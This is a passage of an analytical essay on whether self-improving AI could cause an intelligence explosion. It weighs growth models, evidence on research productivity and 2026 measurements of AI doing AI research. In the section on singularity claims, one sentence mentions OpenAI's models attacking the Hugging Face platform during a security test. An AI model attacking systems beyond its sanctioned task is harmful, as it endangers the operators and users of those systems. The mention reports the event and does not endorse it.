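Another weakness is that A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. If an AI system needs half as much computing power, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers, but none of them is more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion and notes that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of progress. In its model, each advance makes AI labour cheaper and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, cheaper copies of a system that can't do some of them are of limited use, and a more capable system helps more.

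### The models of Solomonoff and Bostrom

Explosive models are older than this economic work. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. In Ord's account of the argument, computing speed doubles every two years while people do this work. Once AI does it, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years in total, by which time computing speed is infinite.

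In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a similar illustrative model. The rate at which a system improves is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He assumes that a constant effort from people doubles the system's power every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. This requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to the system's power. Bostrom then adds the system's own effort to improve itself, which is proportional to its power. Once the system contributes as much as people do, its power doubles within 7.5 months and becomes infinite within 18 months.

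Both models are much more explosive than the example with r = 1.2. Written as a growth equation, Solomonoff's model has r = 2, and Bostrom's approaches that value as the system's own effort overtakes everyone else's. In Jones's terms, both have λ = 1 and β = 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. Ord objects that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on which Solomonoff's argument rests, has required more and more labour and capital to keep going. The four years and the 18 months therefore illustrate how feedback can produce runaway growth, but they don't predict how long an intelligence explosion would take.

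### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is true only because the equation uses a power of A. If the rate of progress is A log(A) instead, growth is doubly exponential. The logarithm rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it never becomes infinite. If A starts at 10 and we measure time in years, it is about 500 after one year, about 24 million after two and a 21-digit number after three.

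Ord tests whether a growth rule takes A to infinity in a finite time by adding up the time each small increase takes. If A grows at the rate f(A), an increase of dA takes a time of dA/f(A). A has a finite-time singularity if the sum of these times, from the starting level to infinity, is finite. The sum is infinite for f(A) = A log(A) but finite for the similar rule f(A) = A log(A)².

Growth at the rate A log(A) could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number rises, for example because they learn from each other's work. Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the singularity, preferred this form to powers of A above 1. He did not expect a mathematical singularity, because he found it hard to explain "how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord concedes that the range between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity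 is narrow in equations of this kind, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider when he does not treat progress as continuous.

### Rounds of fixed length

In the growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but real feedback loops have a delay. A microphone picks up sound from a nearby loudspeaker only after the sound has travelled between them, so the volume rises in steps, usually too short to hear. When AI helps to design faster chips or train a better model, a round of improvement can take months or years.

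The delay matters even in Solomonoff's model, where the AI researchers get faster computers only at the end of each doubling. If they got every small gain in speed immediately, computing speed would become infinite after about 2.9 years instead of four.

When all the rounds have the same length, the infinity disappears. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by A² in each round. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after the fifth round it is more than three million. The number of digits roughly doubles each time. If A grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would be infinite after one year. With one-year rounds, it has only reached 2 by then, and it is still finite after a thousand years.

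Ord explains that if every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to a finite total, so the total at that date is finite, however steeply the gains grow. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

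- The generation times have a finite total, even for infinitely many rounds.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. It requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, even though they also shrink towards zero. Yampolskiy used this second series to defend the singularity against diminishing returns, but as a series of generation times it rules out a finite-time singularity. Solomonoff's model meets the condition because each round takes half as long as the last.

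The condition on capability is easy to meet, because capability A can rise by the same amount in each round, or even by shrinking amounts, as long as the increases add up to infinity. A finite-time singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on making larger gains in each.

Ord gives two examples to show that exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for falling short on the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. There is no finite-time singularity, because the rounds do not shrink fast enough. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, and A rises by just 1/n. A takes nearly nine years to get from 1 to 10, but this process does have a finite-time singularity, a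 little over a hundred years after it starts.

The growth without the singularity is far more alarming in practical terms. The theorem identifies which processes could go to infinity, but it is a poor guide to which of them would be dangerous.

It is unlikely that any real generation time could shrink to zero. Ord notes that a new technology for printing chips can take decades, and a better method of training can take months. An AI system might redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but this is only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases:

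1. While people do all the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Improvement slows down and levels off.

AI could enter the last phase and level off well before it nears the limits of intelligence itself if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can't support further improvement.

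### What the capability measure means

A finite-time singularity in some measure of AI need not mean anything spectacular. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time becomes infinite when the system becomes perfectly reliable, though its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. A similar measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. If the time horizon became infinite, the system could complete tasks of the kind tested, whatever their length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

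Whether growth is exponential can also depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds that one player beats another, so the odds have improved exponentially. A logarithmic scale can therefore hide faster-than-exponential growth, but it can't hide a finite-time singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit in finite time, so does its logarithm.

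The models also leave out how to check that a system has improved. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external test. AI systems that train themselves do well where they can check answers, as in mathematics and programming, and worse where they cannot. A might therefore rise rapidly only in the checkable fields, and it isn't clear that even unlimited computing power would help with the others.

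### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Ord does not conclude that self-improving AI would be safe or its progress manageable. If AI made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, there would be no finite-time singularity, but governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

A minimum generation time would not rule out very rapid growth either. If every round doubled A and took at least a month, growth would be no faster than exponential, but A could still be 4,096 times as high after one year and nearly 17 million times as high after two. Such growth would be enough for a break in human history if it lasted long enough and A measured something that matters.

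The theorem also makes warning signs harder to interpret. If the monthly growth rate of some measure rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then to 30, the simple growth equation would suggest that a finite-time singularity was coming. Yet the rate could keep rising by ten points a month forever without one. No finite stretch of data can show whether a singularity is coming, because growth could later explode or fade, however fast it looks now. Ord would still count increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This proposal is sensible because generation times should be much easier to measure than intelligence.

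### Scarce computing power

When C stays fixed in the growth equation, the explosion comes from better software alone. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If tests are the scarce resource, adding a million researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

The dispute is about the value of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

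In a standard formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight, starting with one unit of each, a hundredfold increase in labour raises total research effort about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, the same increase does not quite double research effort, and no amount of further labour would take it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for self-improving software. If σ is above 1, computing power is no barrier, and explosive growth again depends on whether λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion.

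Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as we would expect if labour and computing power are substitutes.

However, AI models had also become much larger, so a test on a model of the latest size took more computing power than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such tests a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra tests.

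The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size tests, the crucial quantity in the second estimate, never varies in their data. They admit the second estimate could be "badly wrong". Neither estimate deserves much weight, but the exercise shows what researchers need to measure.

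In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. They grant that companies need months to train a new model from scratch, and that better algorithms often require tests that use a lot of compute. But they think both obstacles can be worked around. More efficient algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training runs and tests in the past, so both could keep getting faster during an explosion.

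In the model with full-size tests, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, but they also make the best models effectively larger, so a company can run no more full-size tests than before. Researchers could instead run small tests and extrapolate from them. If models a thousandth of the size are good enough, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. This is possible, since designing good experiments is a skill, but nobody has shown that the skill could improve indefinitely.

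*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if the computing power needed for tests grows in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it grows this way. In the model of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), human labour can also hold research back if AI can do only some parts of it, and a shortage of data or of computing power for training can limit how capable each new model becomes.

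In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model software research alongside other research sectors. Progress in one sector makes the others more productive, as when better software helps people to design better chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

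An explosion that included hardware could therefore succeed where a software-only one would run short of chips. But its feedback loops would be slower, since chips and factories take much longer to produce than code. Under Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time would rule out the infinity at the end of the simulation, but not necessarily the acceleration before it.

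## Historical evidence on research and growth

Whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Mathematical models don't settle that rate, but the record of past research provides some measurements of it. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the fullest sceptical case built on this record. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would grow fast enough, for long enough, to cause a singularity.

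Thorstad's first reason is that growth as fast as in Bostrom's model is so unusual that only very strong evidence should persuade us to expect it. He thinks showing that it is physically possible is not enough. At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In Bostrom's model it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable, though how unusual such growth looks depends on which stretch of history we compare it with.

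### Falling research productivity

Thorstad's second reason is that research productivity, the progress made with a given amount of effort, should fall as a field uses up its easy discoveries. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where anglers catch the easiest fish first and each later catch takes longer.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises tenfold, productivity must have fallen to a tenth. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad dates this eighteenfold fall in productivity to between 1971 and 2014,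 which is enough time for about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

Thorstad cites similar figures from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

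The chip figures are the strongest evidence here, because transistors are easy to count and the goal stayed the same for decades. Drug approvals are a weaker measure because they also depend on how much testing regulators demand, and counting them gives a cure the same weight as a minor variant. Still, the figures all show the same trend, and Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked.

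### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One part that doesn't speed up can also hold back a whole process. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, if nine-tenths of a program's work became instantaneous but the last tenth ran at its old speed, the program would be only ten times faster. Self-improving AI would depend on mines, chip factories and power stations as well as software, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

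This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it allows for a great deal of growth before the limit is reached. AI research that ran ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. He is surely right, but those obstacles might not appear until after the break in history that the hypothesis predicts.

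### Hardware gains and gains in intelligence

Thorstad's fifth reason is that computers have improved far more than what people can do with them. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who does must explain what they mean by intelligence and why it would make machines correspondingly better at designing other machines.

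He supports the point with a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The two games are weak evidence because the Elo scale is logarithmic, which makes exponential progress look linear. But this problem strengthens Thorstad's demand for a clear measure.

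### The growth premises of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is the gap between what Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point. It also comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns would persist through many rounds of self-improvement.

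Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, but the example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, could stay low or fall as AI improves. Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's examples plausible, such as speeding up the first brain emulation, training an AI on more data or running it on more hardware, but argues that none of them suggests the gains would continue until they produced a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight about software might be enough, or that an AI might apply its general reasoning to itself. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the singularity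 hypothesis, since Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

Bostrom assumes in his equation that roughly constant research effort kept Moore's law going. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

This correction weakens the case for explosive growth less than Thorstad thinks. Each doubling of chip density took about 14 per cent more effort than the last, but it also added twice as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor kept falling steeply. With the corrected figure, the exponent r in Bostrom's version of the growth equation drops from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives explosive growth. Thorstad's stronger objection is that Bostrom treats a doubling of hardware as a doubling of intelligence.

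### A population curve that reached infinity

An accelerating trend can fit its data for centuries and then fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* projecting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of being held back by crowding.

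Their model was a growth equation, dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the number of people. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that a k of about 1 fits best, which makes the exponent about 2, the same as in Solomonoff's model of self-improving computers. With that exponent, the population doubles each time half of the time left before the predicted date in 2026 has passed. Counting from 1960, it would double by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018.

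UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who notes that von Foerster's population curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. Willms found that the actual population was still slightly ahead of the curve at the halfway point, in 1994. After that, the population fell far behind. For a year before the final date, the formula gives about 180 billion people, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

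UA.News also cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that the population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The curve required that rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to about 3 per cent in 1993. Because the population had started a little above the curve, its size stayed close to the curve for some thirty years after the rate stopped rising. Anyone who watched the growth rate would have noticed much sooner that the population was no longer following the predicted trend.

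Population growth stopped accelerating because families chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that they made this choice after better medicine, hygiene and food had let more children survive. In Chalmers's terms, the defeater was a lack of inclination rather than ability. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

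Thorstad uses this case to argue that even well-documented rapid growth does not prove that it will continue. He cites Theodore Modis, who warned in 2012 that people who extend accelerating trends tend to overlook that growth may level off. The warning applies to Kurzweil's extended curves. Many things grow along an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. At a tenth of its final height, such a curve is only about 10 per cent below the exponential it first followed, so it is hard to tell from early data where it will end.

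### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for early signs of a singularity in the American economy. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. Cheap computing is not enough to cause it, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace these other inputs. If they are good substitutes, information capital takes over more and more of production and growth speeds up; otherwise, the scarce inputs hold growth back however cheap computing becomes.

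In one of his simulations, the number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, so capital replaces labour fairly easily. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model:

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
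|---|---|---|
| Capital would replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity is close to 1, and the data cannot place it above or below | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would rise | It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income would rise | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital would grow faster than output | It has grown slightly more slowly since 1960 | Failed |
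| Information capital would become a larger part of all capital | Its share has risen, though the share of computers has recently fallen | Passed |
| Industries outside information technology would show fast productivity growth that official figures had missed in their computers and software | They do not, at least not widely | Failed |

Even the two tests that passed suggest that a singularity is many decades away. In the simulation, growth reaches 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, that will happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

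Nordhaus also studied 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that consumers had moved their spending away from the goods that technology was making cheaper fastest. This shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 per cent a year.

These tests are useful because they measure the whole economy instead of the parts that improve fastest. They are less useful as a forecast because the extrapolation, which Nordhaus calls primitive, assumes that AI will not speed up the trends. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that he uses a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Most of his data end by 2015, before AI could write much useful code. He found no sign of an economic singularity then, and checking whether that is still true would require repeating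 the tests with current data.

### Research effort that grows with output

Falling research productivity does not rule out explosive growth if research effort rises fast enough to make up for it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that standard economic models predict explosive growth even when ideas get much harder to find. The models predict this only if AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, who raise output again.

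The chip figures, the best-known evidence for diminishing returns, can be read as compatible with an explosion. If AI did all the research and each doubling of chip density let it supply 14 per cent more effort, chips would keep improving at their old pace. If each doubling supplied more than that, the doublings would come faster and faster. Chips that are twice as dense might run about twice as many AI researchers, an increase far above the required 14 per cent.

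The calculation assumes that AI can do every part of the work and that the extra researchers are as useful as the first ones. Bottlenecks could make both assumptions false. The calculation also concerns the amount of research rather than the intelligence of the researchers. Thorstad sets such economic claims aside as weaker than the one he disputes. But a commenter on a *Summary* of his paper replies that vastly more intellectual work from AI than from people would have much the same practical effect. This is a good reply, because a break in history could happen without any single machine being exceptionally intelligent.

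The commenter also rejects Thorstad's claim that explosive growth would be extraordinary, and cites David Roodman's 2020 analysis, in which economic growth accelerated over the long run. The economist Michael Kremer had similarly argued in 1993 that larger populations produce more ideas, and that better technology then supports an even larger population. Over most of history, population did grow faster as it got larger.

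Von Foerster had fitted a curve to this same acceleration, which stopped in the 1960s. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) attributes its end to a break in the same loop. When population growth slowed, progress no longer produced researchers at the same rate. AI could restore the link by turning money into researchers directly. The record therefore supports Thorstad's warning about extending trends, but it also suggests that growth can accelerate for a very long time while the number of researchers rises with output.

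### The evidence of human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a MIRI technical report, uses much older evidence, from the evolution of the human brain. Yudkowsky estimates that about 3.2 million years separate the apelike *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the second stretch should have taken far longer than the first.

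His other evidence is brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A mutation that makes it more efficient can lead to a smaller brain that thinks as well as before, or to a larger one that thinks better. If better thinking had brought little advantage, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The fact that the increase was only fourfold also counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires vastly more hardware.

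Yudkowsky considers the objection that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more and more strongly, which would hide the rising difficulty of improving it. He replies that a mutation with a small advantage usually dies out. One that improves an animal's reproductive success by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. If the benefits of each mutation had become tiny, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped. He admits that this argument is weaker if small differences in intelligence brought large rewards, for example because everyone wanted the cleverest mate.

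Yudkowsky's argument makes it unlikely that returns to better brains fell sharply on the way to human intelligence. But Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers's use of Turing applies here too, since the argument covers only one part of the curve and ends at the human level. Evolution also found its improvements by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky accepts that what is hard for evolution is almost certainly different from what is hard for engineers.

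### Human and machine researchers

Nearly all the evidence on research productivity is about research done by people. As Yudkowsky points out, farming, science and computers all made people more productive without giving them faster neurons or better mental algorithms. The historical record has no close precedent for an AI that improves its own design.

People are also inefficient researchers. They spend years at school learning what others already know, and they explain their ideas to one another slowly, in speech and writing. An AI system could pass on everything it has learned by being copied. Thorstad accepts that research productivity has fallen partly because each researcher has more to learn, and that machines would handle this better. He maintains that the rest of the fall comes from the problems themselves, because the easy ones run out whether people or machines do the research.

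Nobody has measured how much of the extra research effort behind each doubling in the chip industry comes from human limitations. If half of it did, machine researchers would need about 7 per cent more effort for each doubling instead of 14.

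## Measurements of AI systems and of AI doing AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build new ones, so researchers can look for Good's feedback loop directly instead of having to rely on the history of human research.

### Claims that the singularity has arrived

On 22 July 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent advances in AI that mentioned an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that Altman said on a podcast three days later, "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam writes in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis saw current AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

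In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that nobody claiming the singularity has arrived has defined it, so he tries several definitions. If it means that technology has grown beyond human control, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the machines off. If it means that people have merged with computers, it may be decades or even centuries away. If it means that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, AI should be able to do whatever the best humans can. By Marcus's count, AI has managed at most two of the ten such feats he once listed for a bet.

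Marcus also points out that companies are quietly rehiring people. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could start in a few laboratories long before most employers noticed. Bostrom's comparison with a black hole suggests that people might not notice it at all. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes Vinge, who expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved.

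The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Shivam cites, doubts that even Altman believes the threshold has been reached, because Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

An intelligence explosion should be easier to detect than a singularity in some looser sense, because it requires AI to become capable of research, take over a growing share of it, and make AI progress faster as a result. Each step can happen without the next. A model can do well on tests and still be of little use in a laboratory, and a laboratory can hand most of its work to AI and still have to wait for chips. Good's loop operates only if AI makes AI progress faster, and an explosion also requires the speed-up to keep growing as AI improves.

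### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

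| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, and the trend since 2024 turned out to be much faster. METR updated the chart again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

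Doubling times have therefore become shorter than they were before 2024. Before the November update, METR had already estimated them at about four months, and the change to 3.6 months is too small to count as further acceleration given how rough the measurements are. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval is as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At one doubling every four months, the interval covers about fifteen months of progress.

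Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the hours mean much. A computer can mark every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. This goes a little too far, because METR gives all the models the same tasks and the later ones clearly do better. But his objections are a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of ordinary work.

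The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining scores on many benchmarks into one number so that models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI put the index's growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both measures rely mostly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

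In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tried to overcome such problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to use for tasks where success is slow to confirm or hard to define, such as choosing a research direction.

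### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do on work their own staff give them. Naam estimates from these data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates of this 80 per cent time horizon based on benchmarks are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one.

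Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while a specialist working on familiar code might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about eight months of progress at METR's rate.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. If this continues, waiting a few more months will not close the gap. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and staff may give a better model messier work, which would hold down its success rate. Even so, data on real research are a better guide to self-improvement than tests designed to be easy to mark.

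### The share of AI research that AI does

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude led this work under human supervision. Claude also writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. That figure is easier to check than the 26 per cent, but it includes much routine programming.

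OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. People still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Anthropic has also compared Claude with people on particular problems, and Shivam reports two of the results. In one experiment, Claude Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times faster on average, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In the other, Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear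 target.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a less clear target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and better models have appeared since. But the agents failed at the same kind of work as in METR's open-ended tests, which requires judging whether a result is worth having.

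These experiments suggest that AI can already do much of the work of AI research. Even if people still had to choose the questions, a laboratory could move much faster by leaving the rest to AI, until choosing questions became the bottleneck.

### Whether AI makes researchers faster

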